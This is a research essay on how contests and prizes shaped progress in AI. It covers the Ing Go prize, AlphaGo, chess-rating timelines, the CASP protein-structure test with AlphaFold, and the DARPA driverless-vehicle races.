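| 14 | 150,000 | Handtalk won in 1995 |
| 12 | 200,000 | Handtalk won in 1995 |
| 10 | 250,000 | Handtalk won in 1997 |
| 8 | 400,000 | Unclaimed |
| None | 40,000,000 | Unclaimed |

The handicap fell by about one move a year between 1991 and 1997, a pace that would have led to an even game by about 2007, but progress then stalled. The organisers say in computer-go.info's *1998 ING Cup* (1998) that a moderate amateur could beat the best program. In 2000, the last year of the offer, the winning program, Wulu, lost all three of its nine-stone handicap games against local youngsters, according to computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships*.

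The top prize was probably a weak incentive because it was so unlikely to be won. A programmer with a 1% chance of winning $1.6 million would win $16,000 on average, about the value of the eight-move prize, for years of work. All the handicap prizes that programs won came to about $28,000.

The field was also small, usually 12 to 16 programs, and not all Go programs were independent attempts. At another tournament in 1998, organisers disqualified the first- and second-placed programs for plagiarising Handtalk. Such copying limited what a sponsor could expect to gain from more entrants.

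But technical problems held Go programs back more than a lack of money did. A Go position can have up to 361 legal moves, so even with ideal pruning, looking one move further ahead could require a computer 19 times as fast. If computer speed doubled every two years, that would take more than eight years. Go programs also had no simple way to score a position, because the number of stones is a poor guide to who is winning. *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989) put the best Go program about twenty levels behind the world champion and the best chess program only about three levels behind Kasparov.

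### Monte Carlo search and AlphaGo

In August 2006, Taipei Times (2006) reported that no Go program had come close to beating a professional. That same year, researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which largely avoided the scoring problem. A program using this method plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end and counts how often each first move leads to a win. It then tries promising moves more often, while still testing those it has tried less.

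One common version picks the move with the highest value of w/n + c√(ln N / n), where w is the move's wins, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the total number of games so far and c controls how much to explore. Suppose c is 1 and the program has played 100 games. A move with 30 wins from 50 games gets 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90, and one with 5 wins from 10 games gets 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18. The program tries the second move next, despite its lower win rate, because it has tried that move fewer times. It applies the same rule to the replies, so it searches the most promising lines of play more deeply.

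In 2008 the program MoGo beat a professional after receiving a nine-stone handicap, and in 2013 Crazy Stone beat one after receiving four stones. Both wins came years after the Ing Prize lapsed. Contests may still have helped good methods spread, because programs had been competing in monthly online tournaments since 2005.

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, then added deep neural networks. In its program AlphaGo, one network suggested plausible moves and another estimated each side's chance of winning. The search used both to decide which moves to examine and how good they were. The move-suggesting network first learned from games between strong human players, and AlphaGo also improved by playing against itself. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

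It is hard to judge how far AlphaGo broke from the trend, because it also used far more hardware and data than earlier programs. The blogger srconstantin cites AI policy researcher Miles Brundage's argument that the result was not very surprising given those resources and the effort behind them. In DeepMind's tests, exponential growth in hardware produced at most roughly linear gains in rating.

### Why IBM and DeepMind joined in

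In both famous matches, the company behind the program put up the prize money. IBM paid $700,000 to the winner and $400,000 to the loser in 1997, and Google offered $1 million for the match with Lee, so the prize money was not an incentive for either company. The Fredkin Prize was tiny compared with what IBM spent, and the Ing Prize had lapsed long before DeepMind existed. The companies gained publicity, which depended on the public already regarding chess and Go as tests of intelligence.

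IBM and DeepMind also joined late. IBM started after Deep Thought had beaten a grandmaster, and DeepMind after Monte Carlo search had brought Go programs to a strong amateur level. This fits the view that hardware and methods determined roughly when a champion would lose, and that the companies chose problems that were already close to solvable.

Experts did not agree beforehand that beating the best human at chess was within reach. A panel at a 1984 computing conference was split on whether a program would ever do it. Around 1990, the team behind Hitech argued that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future, while Deep Thought's team projected a rating of 3400. In *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), Jonathan Schaeffer, who worked on game-playing programs, expected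 conventional methods to fall short "for a long time to come". Another panellist, Tony Marsland, thought the champion would lose a 12-game match within 25 years. Kasparov lost a six-game match to Deep Blue six years later, in 1997.

Matches seem to have mattered most near the end, when a workable method already existed. In chess, a known method improved with computing power, so a company could reach the goal sooner by buying more of it. Go had no such method in the 1990s, and even a million-dollar prize did little. Once one existed, the chance of a famous victory probably persuaded DeepMind to spend more on Go, and sooner, than it otherwise would have.

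### Fifty years, thirty years or ten

AI Impacts' estimate of about 49 years for chess runs from the 800-rated program of 1957 to Rybka in 2006. Other reasonable start and end points give very different answers:

| Starting level | Year reached | Years to Deep Blue's win in 1997 | Years to a higher rating than any human's in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, about 800 | 1957 | 40 | 49 |
| Master, 2200 | about 1982 | 15 | 24 |
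| Grandmaster, 2552 | 1988 | 9 | 18 |

Forecasts of AI's progress from the level of a median professional to that of the best should use the lower rows, because the 49-year figure includes decades when programs were worse than any professional.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from human beginner level to the top human level. They reached beginner level some time before 1987, and AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in 2017. The first Go program dates from 1968, but nobody knows how well it played. If it already played as well as a human beginner, the crossing took 49 years, the same as in chess. The two estimates therefore don't show that programs mastered Go faster than chess.

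The early Go record is poor because programs rarely played in human tournaments, so they had no ratings. Chess programs entered human tournaments from 1967 and had their own championships from 1970, and these contests recorded the play of many weak programs. If chess records had begun at master level, as they might have without contests, programs would appear to have crossed the range of human skill in 15 to 24 years.

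Contests can therefore distort the apparent speed of progress in both directions. Early tournaments make the crossing look longer because they record its slow beginning, while a company's spending on a match can shorten the end. In chess, the choice of starting level changes the measured length of the crossing by 25 years or more, whereas IBM may have shortened it by five to nine years.

### Racing fruit flies

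In the mid-1960s the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is cheap to keep and breeds quickly. After Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy (1997) complained in *AI as Sport* that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

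McCarthy named three human abilities that tournament programs had neglected: ignoring unpromising moves, rejecting a move because a similar one had failed, and dividing the board into regions to think about separately. Programmers had tried the first two and dropped them because examining every move won more games. He argued that on a board four times as wide, people would play almost as well as usual, but programs couldn't search deeply.

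Schaeffer had similarly complained in 1991 that, because faster programs won more games, people worked on making a program 10% faster when they could have been working on programs that learn. Competition also discouraged openness. IBM dismantled Deep Blue after the match and, according to Ensmenger, never explained its workings to researchers' satisfaction.

On the same 1991 panel, Marsland replied that twenty years of championships amounted to a long series of experiments that had clearly shown which methods worked. He wanted researchers in machine translation and theorem proving to compete in the same way. David Wilkins, another panellist, pointed out that search techniques from chess had spread to other areas of AI despite very little funding. But he agreed that chess had become less useful as hardware improved, and recommended Go, or contests in which programs learn the rules of a new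 game only when the match begins.

Go provided evidence for both sides. Programmers had to find new methods for it, as McCarthy and Wilkins had hoped, and those methods proved more general than Deep Blue's. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself, reached a chess rating of nearly 3500 in 2017. But McCarthy had also thought a Go program would have to divide the board into regions. AlphaGo has no explicit step that does this, although its networks may have learned something similar.

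McCarthy proposed keeping the tournaments but strictly limiting computing power, perhaps to one second per move on identical personal computers. This would have rewarded better ideas over bigger machines. It would also have shown how fast chess programs improved at a fixed level of computing power, which the ratings of Belle, Deep Thought and Deep Blue cannot show.

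## Case record: CASP, the blind test of protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but working out the shape may take months or years. Every two years since 1994, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested how well computer programs predict the shape from the order.

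CASP's winners get recognition, not money. Its rules stayed roughly the same through a decade in which predictions hardly improved, and from 2018 to 2020, when predictions improved so much that CASP's co-founder John Moult called the main problem "largely solved". Something other than the contest must therefore explain much of the faster progress.

### How a round works

CASP (2026) describes the steps of the latest round, CASP17:

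1. Laboratories offer structures that they have solved or expect to solve soon. They keep them out of papers, preprints and the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of known structures, until the prediction phase is over.
2. From late April to the end of July, the organisers publish the amino-acid sequences of these targets.
3. Research groups send in predicted structures by the end of August. Automated servers have only a few days for each target, while groups that use human judgement have longer.
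4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory structures. Nobody may compete in a category that they assess.
5. The organisers publish the results and hold an open conference. Groups that have not submitted a description of their method get no talk and no recognition from the assessors.

CASP is harder to game than most shared benchmarks because no program can have memorised the answers, and entrants get no interim scores that would let them pick whichever of many variants happened to score best. In the 2024 round, CASP16, 110 groups from 22 countries submitted over 128,000 predictions for 101 targets, according to the organisers' overview by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*.

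Luck can still affect how the organisers chart progress, because they take the best prediction for each target from any group, and nobody could have known in advance which group would do best on each target. In 2024 this composite scored slightly higher than the best single group.

### How CASP scores a prediction

CASP's main measure is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score, which runs from 0 to 100. Software lays the predicted chain over the real one as closely as it can. It then counts the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). GDT_TS is the average of the four percentages:

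GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If 40% of a protein's amino acids are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and 92% within 8, the score is 68.

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi (2020) estimates that a random prediction scores about 20, one with roughly the right overall shape about 50, and one with an accurate overall shape about 70. A prediction scores above 90 only if the small details are also right, and CASP's organisers treat such scores as competitive with experiment. Even a perfect program would be very unlikely to score 100, because the laboratory structures also contain errors.

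A stricter version, GDT_HA, halves the four distances. If 20% of the amino acids in the example are within half an ångström, its GDT_HA is only 50, so the same prediction can look close to a solution on the original score but far from one on GDT_HA. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi (2018) considered GDT_HA more appropriate for most practical uses, but warned that both scores average over the whole protein and can hide an error in the small pocket where a drug would bind.

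### Ten slow years, then AlphaFold

Prediction is easier when the Protein Data Bank already contains a related protein whose shape can serve as a template. CASP's summary of past rounds treats proteins with and without templates separately:

| Years | Proteins with a template | Proteins without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2004 | Large gains | First reasonably accurate model, probably in 2000 |
| 2004–2014 | Small gains | Progress mainly on proteins of up to 120 amino acids |
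| 2016 | More improvement in two years than in the previous ten | Best models average 52.9 |
| 2018 | Gain since 2014 is twice that of 2004–2014 | Best models average 65.7 |
| 2020 | Average of 92 | About 85 on difficult targets |

Progress per year on proteins with templates was thus about five times as fast between 2014 and 2018 as in the decade before. AlQuraishi describes the results on proteins without templates as basically flat for roughly ten years before 2012, but the organisers report sustained progress, though mostly on small proteins. CASP ran on schedule throughout, so a trusted test was not enough to produce rapid progress.

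DeepMind first entered in 2018, with a program called AlphaFold. AlQuraishi estimated that the best score on proteins without templates rose about 1.8 times as much as the recent trend predicted. The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, improved by almost exactly the predicted amount. AlQuraishi told readers to take the comparison with "a mountainful of salt", because the trend covered only the rounds from 2012 to 2016 and targets vary in difficulty.

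AlQuraishi (2019) notes in *AlphaFold at CASP13* that academic groups had made about as large a jump between 2014 and 2016, with few if any headlines. AlphaFold also came first only on proteins without templates, while Zhang's group won on those with templates (AlQuraishi 2019).

AlphaFold2, DeepMind's entry in 2020, had a median score of 92.4 and made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, whereas the first AlphaFold had done so for about a third. Only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. Three of those were for parts of larger complexes, and the other two were for structures measured by NMR, a technique often used on floppy proteins. The organisers found the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous few rounds.

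As in chess, how long progress took depends on the starting point. On proteins without templates, programs took about 20 years to get from the first reasonable model to accuracy that often rivalled experiment, but only four years to get there from an average score of 53.

How fast progress looks also depends on the measure. CASP used to track how well programs predicted which amino acids touch in the folded protein. The best group's precision, meaning the share of its predicted contacts that were real, rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. It did not noticeably increase in 2020, even though that year brought the biggest advance in CASP's history.

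Protein structure predictions are judged against laboratory measurements, not experts' guesses, so there is no range of human skill to compare them with in the usual sense. The nearest equivalent is the comparison between automated servers and groups that added human judgement. These groups did better for much of CASP's history, but in 2024 the best performer on single proteins was a server.

### Where AlphaFold's ideas and data came from

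The gains after 2012 began with using evolution to infer which amino acids are close together in the folded protein. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other more likely to survive. Suppose position 30 has a positive charge and position 85 a negative one, so they attract each other. In a related species where position 30 has become negative, position 85 will tend to be positive. A program can line up thousands of related sequences, look for positions that change together and infer which ones are close in space.

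Several academic groups made this work after 2010. The method needs many related sequences, which cheaper DNA sequencing kept supplying. In 2016 Jinbo Xu's group used a deep neural network to interpret the whole table of paired positions at once. AlQuraishi regards this as the field's closest parallel to deep learning's 2012 breakthrough in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Xu then moved from predicting whether two amino acids touch to predicting how far apart they are.

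DeepMind seems to have come up with the idea of predicting distances independently. Xu's program kept only the most likely distance for each pair, while AlphaFold kept the probability of every distance and converted these into a kind of energy. If the network gives a 60% chance that two amino acids are 6 to 8 ångströms apart, and a reference model gives 10%, the energy for that distance, in simplified form, is −ln(0.60/0.10), or about −1.8. A distance gets a positive energy if the network gives it a lower probability than the reference model does. The program then adjusts the chain to minimize the total energy.

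AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from simple ideas like this and half from excellent engineering of the network. AlphaFold2 worked directly from the related sequences, without first reducing them to pairwise statistics, and DeepMind trained the whole system together, from sequences to finished structure.

Both programs learned from the Protein Data Bank, which holds protein structures determined through decades of laboratory work. Some of those structures came from the Structural Genomics Initiative, a large publicly funded effort that AlQuraishi credits with partly setting the stage for DeepMind. This focused effort to produce data may have mattered as much as the contest.

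### What CASP contributed

CASP gave DeepMind a reason to choose protein structure prediction. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (2026), Moult says the company picked a problem where it could show itself and the world "whether they succeeded or not in a clean way". AlQuraishi reports that Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, said the company liked well-defined problems with clear objectives and metrics.

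The contest also made DeepMind's results more believable. The company had almost no record in molecular science in 2018, and AlQuraishi thinks its results would have been much less convincing outside CASP. DeepMind could have tested AlphaFold privately on newly released structures, but outsiders would have had to trust that no answers had leaked into the training data.

CASP also helped good methods spread. Twenty-six methods in 2016 predicted contacts better than the best method of 2014. The ideas were already published, so groups might have adopted them without CASP, but a blind comparison shows everyone which ones work.

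AlQuraishi's forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much DeepMind sped up progress. In 2018 he did not expect scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s. The second-best group in 2020 was roughly on course for what he had predicted for 2022. If he was right about the academic groups, DeepMind brought this level of accuracy forward by perhaps seven or eight years, close to the estimate of how much sooner IBM brought about the defeat of the world chess champion.

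That is one expert's guess, made before anyone knew how hard the problem was. It may be too low, because by 2020 the academic groups had learned from the first AlphaFold. CASP deserves credit for only part of those years, since DeepMind might have taken up the problem without it.

CASP was cheap by comparison. *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the US National Institutes of Health's record of its grant, lists $638,990 for fiscal 2023, or about $1.3 million per two-year round at that rate. This excludes the entrants' own spending and the cost of determining the target structures, which laboratories mostly do for their own reasons. If the contest hastened AlphaFold2 by even a few months, it was probably a bargain. The grant's project period ended on 31 May 2025, but the organisers still held CASP17 in 2026.

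Other biologists have adopted the format. Bigler-Coyne, writing for the NIH institute that funded CASP, credits CASP with inspiring CAFA, in which programs predict what proteins do. The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* describes a newer, similar contest, the Arc Institute's Virtual Cell Challenge.

### The cost of a two-year cycle

AlQuraishi called the 2018 result "a serious indictment of academic science". Dozens of academic groups, with probably low hundreds of researchers in total, had worked on the problem for decades, and a DeepMind team of about ten beat them. He blamed CASP for part of this, because groups guarded their discoveries until the results came out and so learned from one another only once every two years.

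AlQuraishi's best example is from 2018. Xu's group was predicting distances, which are more informative than contacts, but had only simple software for turning them into a structure. Zhang's group had sophisticated folding software but still used contacts as its input. AlQuraishi thinks combining the two might have rivalled AlphaFold. Xu posted his method as a preprint only a few weeks before the results, too late for rivals to use it in that round.

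This fits the result of the immunology contest on TopCoder, where the group whose members could read one another's programs produced the best program. Sharing doesn't always help the leaders, though. In 2024 a team called MassiveFold gave all entrants about 8,000 candidate structures for each of many targets. Some weaker groups did better as a result, but in general the predictions got no closer to the laboratory structures.

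The two-year cycle also can't explain the whole gap between DeepMind and the universities. AlQuraishi points out that academic laboratories employ few professional software engineers, that their students and junior researchers keep leaving, and that careers depend on individual credit. DeepMind's description of AlphaFold2 listed 18 people as joint first authors, which would be unusual at a university.

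He wanted groups to publish more often between rounds, using standard datasets that don't split related proteins between training and test data. He had built one such dataset, ProteinNet. Researchers could then show progress within months, but they would be testing themselves on answers that were already public. CASP has kept its blind rounds and now also runs online special-interest groups.

AlQuraishi was even harsher about drug companies. He accused them of neglecting basic research and letting an outsider with almost no experience in molecular science beat them at a problem much closer to their business than to Google's. But the companies had a reason to hold back. AlQuraishi himself wrote in 2020 that even fast, routine structure determination would not fundamentally change drug discovery, because most of the cost comes later. He thought basic research would have been worth funding anyway,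 partly to attract good machine-learning researchers.

By then AlQuraishi also saw a drawback to DeepMind's speed. If the same advances had taken ten years instead of four, several laboratories would probably have developed and published different ideas, some useful for other problems. Once somebody has solved a problem, it is hard to publish a different solution. He said he would still rather have AlphaFold2.

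### The same rules with less data

CASP tests more than single proteins, which allows a comparison between problems that share organisers, rules and many of the entrants. Kryshtafovych and colleagues give these results for deep learning in 2024:

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | About as accurate as laboratory error allows for most targets |
| Complexes of several proteins | Very large gains since 2020, with room for more |
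| Antibodies bound to their targets | Partly successful, with poor scores on three of eight even for a strong group |
| Drug-like molecules bound to proteins | Clearly better than a popular older program, with about half the predictions accurate enough to be useful |
| RNA | No better than older methods |

Like protein, RNA is a chain molecule that can fold into complicated shapes. CASP's organizers added it as a trial category in 2022, hoping that the methods that had worked well on proteins would also work on RNA. The 2024 round had 42 RNA targets, and almost all predictions were poor unless a related structure was available as a template. Programs usually found the standard pairings between RNA's building blocks but missed most of the unusual ones. The best group combined an older physics-based method with AlphaFold3, DeepMind's 2024 program for predicting how proteins, RNA and other molecules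 fit together.

The organisers think the most likely reason is a lack of examples to learn from. The Protein Data Bank contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, and it released just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. RNA may also be harder to predict because its parts interact differently.

The comparison is imperfect because protein prediction had been part of CASP for 24 years when AlphaFold arrived, while RNA had been part of it for only two by 2024. The contest may not have had time to work for RNA. But RNA already had a separate series of blind tests, RNA-Puzzles, and a large body of earlier research, and DeepMind had built a program that could handle it. The case at least shows that CASP's rules and DeepMind's skills do not quickly produce a breakthrough on every problem.

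Results on protein complexes suggest that accuracy depends on more than the number of known structures. AlQuraishi guessed in 2020 that there were about a tenth as many examples of complexes as of single proteins. Yet one measure of accuracy on complexes nearly doubled between 2020 and 2022, after groups adapted AlphaFold2. Its training on single proteins probably helped, because two proteins fit together in much the same way as two parts of one protein. Much less of what a program learns from proteins applies to RNA.

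Predicting how antibodies bind remains difficult because an antibody and the virus it attacks do not share the long evolutionary history that lets programs spot matching mutations. Some groups have made progress by generating many more candidate structures, and the most successful group also combined AlphaFold with older physics-based software.

A Kaggle contest then opened RNA structure prediction to a wider range of entrants. According to CASP's call for targets, it led to the same conclusion as the 2024 round, that deep learning was usually no better than classical methods and that both failed badly without related structures. According to the title of the preprint describing it, the contest advanced predictions that use templates, which are known related structures. The additional entrants seem to have found better ways to use known structures but could not make up for a lack of them.

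Predicting how strongly a drug-like molecule binds to a protein was harder still. The best rankings in 2024 had a Kendall's τ of 0.42, which means they put about 71% of pairs of molecules in the right order (ignoring ties), compared with 50% for guessing. The rankings did not improve when the organisers then gave entrants the laboratory structures of the bound molecules. So better structure prediction would not have been enough, at least with the methods entrants were using.

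### Saturation and the 2026 round

Scores on single proteins improved slightly from 2020 to 2022 and hardly at all from 2022 to 2024, even though AlphaFold3 came out between those last two rounds. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* describes predicting the fold of a single domain, a part of a protein that folds as a unit, as nearly solved. Most remaining errors involve large proteins. Of the 21 protein units on which the best score was below 90, 18 came from targets of at least 500 amino acids.

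A graph of CASP scores looks similarly flat before 2012, when programs were failing, and after 2020, when they had almost reached the highest score that laboratory errors allow. The slope alone doesn't distinguish the two situations.

AlphaFold's success also made the entrants more alike. "Everyone is using AlphaFold," Zhang says in Nature's *After AlphaFold* (2022). Most of the 200 methods in the 2024 round still incorporated some version of it, so the round had far fewer than 200 independent attempts. The best groups in most categories did slightly better than AlphaFold alone, often by generating more candidates or choosing the related sequences more carefully.

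In August 2026 Scientific American reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team, and that many of the staff moves had happened more than a year earlier. Moult was not surprised, since DeepMind had achieved what it set out to do. The company had kept working on AlphaFold after it won in 2020, releasing AlphaFold3 four years later. But a company that enters a contest for a clear, measurable success has less reason to stay once it has achieved one, and Moult says many related problems remain unsolved.

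For the 2026 round, CASP's organisers asked laboratories for targets in areas where deep learning still struggles, such as antibodies, RNA and very large proteins. Their rule of thumb was that a structure AlphaFold3 can already predict well is probably too easy. Choosing harder targets directs effort to where there is more to gain, but it makes scores harder to compare with those from earlier rounds, because the average could fall even if every program had improved.

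It also puts AlphaFold3 at a disadvantage. Suppose AlphaFold3 and a rival each fail on 20% of proteins, independently of each other. On a test made up only of AlphaFold3's failures, the rival would succeed 80% of the time and AlphaFold3 never, even though the two are equally good. The real effect should be much smaller, because the organisers did not apply the rule that strictly and most rivals share many of AlphaFold's weaknesses.

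On 30 November 2026, the day the CASP17 conference was scheduled to open in Rome, the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin announced that its joint team with Nankai University had come first in several categories, including single proteins, immune complexes and protein complexes overall, according to a Xinhua report by Mao and Yang (2026), *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the most promising structure. This is a sensible response to the 2024 results, in which some group usually had a good answer but no group had one every time. First places do not show how much the predictions improved. To measure that, the assessors would need to run the leading 2024 programs, unchanged, on the 2026 targets.

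## Case record: two cash prizes with fixed targets, the DARPA races and the Netflix Prize

In the 2000s DARPA and Netflix each offered a large cash prize for reaching a fixed target, unlike CASP, which has run for three decades without prize money or a final target. Teams reached both targets within three years. Culliton, Tu and colleagues write in *Industry competitions* that the DARPA races significantly accelerated the development of self-driving cars and that the Netflix Prize demonstrated the power of industry contests. Both records are detailed enough to check how much of that speed depends on the start and end points chosen.

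### Three races

In 2003 DARPA announced a race across the Mojave Desert for vehicles with nobody on board and nobody steering remotely. The fastest vehicle to finish the course in under ten hours would win the entire prize. DARPA held the race in 2004 and 2005, then moved it to city streets in 2007.

| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 60 miles of streets in a mock city |
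| Prize money | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |
| Starters | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None | 5 | 6 |
| Best result | About 7 miles | Stanley (Stanford), just under 6 hours 54 minutes | Boss (Carnegie Mellon), just over 4 hours |

DARPA (2006) told Congress that 106 teams applied for the first race, in 2004, and 195 for the second, in 2005. Carnegie Mellon's entry got furthest in the first race, then took a hairpin turn too fast. Another vehicle hit a fence, and some never moved. Nineteen months later Stanley, a Volkswagen that a Stanford team had fitted with lasers and computers, won the second race by about 11 minutes. Some accounts list only four finishers in that race, because the fifth, a truck called TerraMax, stopped overnight and took longer than the ten hours allowed.

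The best distance rose from 7 miles to 132, and might have risen further on a longer course. But the median vehicle of the 23 covered only 26 miles, a fifth of the route.

In the 2007 Urban Challenge, driverless vehicles shared the streets of a former air base with about three dozen conventional cars and had to merge, pass, park and cross junctions. According to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007), 150 DARPA officials judged the vehicles against the California drivers' handbook. The order at the finish therefore did not decide the result, and DARPA's accounts of that order conflict. According to its current history, Boss crossed the line 19 minutes ahead of Stanford's Junior, but according to an older page, *The DARPA Urban Challenge*, Junior finished a minute ahead of Boss.

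### What changed in nineteen months

Before each desert race, DARPA told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup truck could manage the course. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) explain in *Stanley* that they therefore treated the race as a software problem.

Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file that described the route as 2,935 points, with the width and speed limit of each stretch. Stanley therefore only had to stay on the track and avoid obstacles, not find its own way across the desert. But the file was too imprecise to follow blindly. In the hardest mountain pass, Stanley drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the file's centre line, and the team suspected that keeping to the centre would have been fatal in many places.

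The vehicle detected obstacles using five lasers on its roof, which measured the height of the ground up to about 25 metres ahead. The simplest method marks a spot as an obstacle if two nearby measurements differ in height by more than 15 centimetres. This works badly on a bouncing vehicle. If the software misjudges the vehicle's tilt by half a degree, a point 25 metres away appears about 22 centimetres too high or too low (25 × tan 0.5°), which is enough for flat road to be marked as an obstacle. In the team's data, the simple method marked 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacles.

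The team noticed that these errors grew with the time between the two measurements, because the estimate of the vehicle's tilt drifted. The improved software marked an obstacle only when the height difference was too large for drift to be a likely explanation.

The team used machine learning to tune several of the software's settings. A person drove the car over clear ground. A program labelled everything under the wheels as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacles, then changed one setting at a time and kept any change that separated the two better. Tuning cut the share of drivable ground wrongly marked as obstacles from 12.6% to 0.002%. The share of the side strips marked as obstacles barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.0%. Both figures are low because most of the ground beside a desert track is also flat.

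The lasers had enough range for driving at 25 mph, but the team estimated from the 2004 course that Stanley would need to reach 35 mph. A camera extended the range to about 70 metres. The software learned the colours of the ground that the lasers had just found drivable and looked for similar colours further away. It could adapt from tarmac to grass in less than a second. If it found no clear road within 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 mph. The team estimated that without the camera, Stanley would have finished about 11 minutes later, possibly behind one of Carnegie Mellon's vehicles.

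The team also recorded how far Stanley drove, on average, before a person had to intervene. In December 2004 the figure was about 1 mile, and by July 2005 it was 20. In the last 418 miles before the qualifying event, nobody had to intervene.

Those figures help explain why progress looked so sudden. If failures happen at random, once every m miles on average, the chance of finishing a 132-mile course is e^(−132/m). At 20 miles per failure, the chance is about 0.1%. At 400 miles, which the last tests suggest but do not establish, it is 72%. So Stanley became twenty times more reliable between December and July but still had almost no chance of finishing, and a second twentyfold improvement made finishing likely. Someone who looked only at whether vehicles finished would have missed the first improvement.

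### Two decades of groundwork

In Physics Today's *Incentive prizes reinvented to solve problems* (2010), Peter Diamandis said that the US Defense Department had spent well over $200 million on autonomous vehicles between 1980 and 2000 with very little success, and that Stanford then did far better for $500,000. Diamandis founded the X Prize Foundation, so he has an interest in promoting prizes.

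That comparison leaves out much of what Stanley cost. The $500,000 matches an estimate by Sebastian Thrun, the team's leader, in Tweney's *Eyes on the Prize*. But about 50 people worked on the car, including staff from Volkswagen, and a year of full-time work by that many engineers would cost several million dollars. DARPA spent another $7.8 million running the 2005 event, nearly four times the prize.

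It also leaves out what earlier research provided. Thrun and colleagues say their road-finding software builds on a long history of work and cite neural networks for autonomous driving from 1991. Their method of labelling the ground by having a person drive over it resembles one from 1993. They also mention systems that had shown impressive results in traffic in the 1990s, whereas Stanley could not drive in traffic. Carnegie Mellon, where some of that research took place, came second and third in 2005 and won in 2007.

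Seven miles was therefore a poor measure of what twenty years of research had achieved. It was the best that 15 teams could do at a new task with about a year's notice. Stanford's team formed in July 2004, four months after the first race, and won the second race 15 months later. Results would probably have improved even without better methods, because teams had more time to build and test their vehicles.

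The races did attract newcomers, who made up 160 of the 195 applicants in 2005. DARPA also published the teams' technical papers so that teams could learn from one another. Team DAD, from Morgan Hill in California, placed mid-field in 2005 and covered only 26 miles, but its vehicle carried an important new device, a rotating unit with 64 laser sensors. Two years later, Junior's main sensor was a rotating laser with 64 scan lines.

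The races probably led somebody to combine all these parts into a reliable vehicle sooner. How much sooner is unclear, because there is no similar field without a race for comparison.

### From the finish line to a taxi service

Thrun later reviewed the races in *Toward Robotic Cars* and judged the vehicles still far too unreliable for practical use. He thought every component had to become orders of magnitude more reliable.

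A rough calculation supports him. His article puts US traffic accidents at nearly 6 million a year, and Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, which works out to roughly one accident every 500,000 miles. In its final tests, Stanley drove 418 miles without an intervention, in a desert with no traffic. That is less than a thousandth of the distance between accidents, though the two figures are not directly comparable because many interventions would not have prevented an accident.

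Nineteen years after the Urban Challenge, driverless taxis are an ordinary service in parts of the United States. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a driverless ride.

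Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Waymo may also still be far from profitable. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter.

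How fast machines learned to drive depends heavily on which of these events one counts from and to:

| Starting point | To the desert finish, 2005 | To the mock city, 2007 | To taxis in 14 cities, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence spending from 1980 | 25 years | 27 years | 46 years |
| First race, March 2004 | 1.6 years | 3.6 years | 22.5 years |

The last column marks the spread of Waymo's driverless service, which had already been carrying paying passengers for some years. The problem is still not fully solved, because the cars do not yet drive everywhere that people do. A forecast of when AI will be economically useful should rely far more on the last column than on the first.

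None of these intervals spans the range of human skill, as the one in chess does. DARPA calculated that the 2005 course would take about six hours at its set speeds, and an ordinary driver in a pickup truck could presumably have finished it. The desert races therefore measured progress towards ordinary human driving, not how quickly machines pass from ordinary to expert level.

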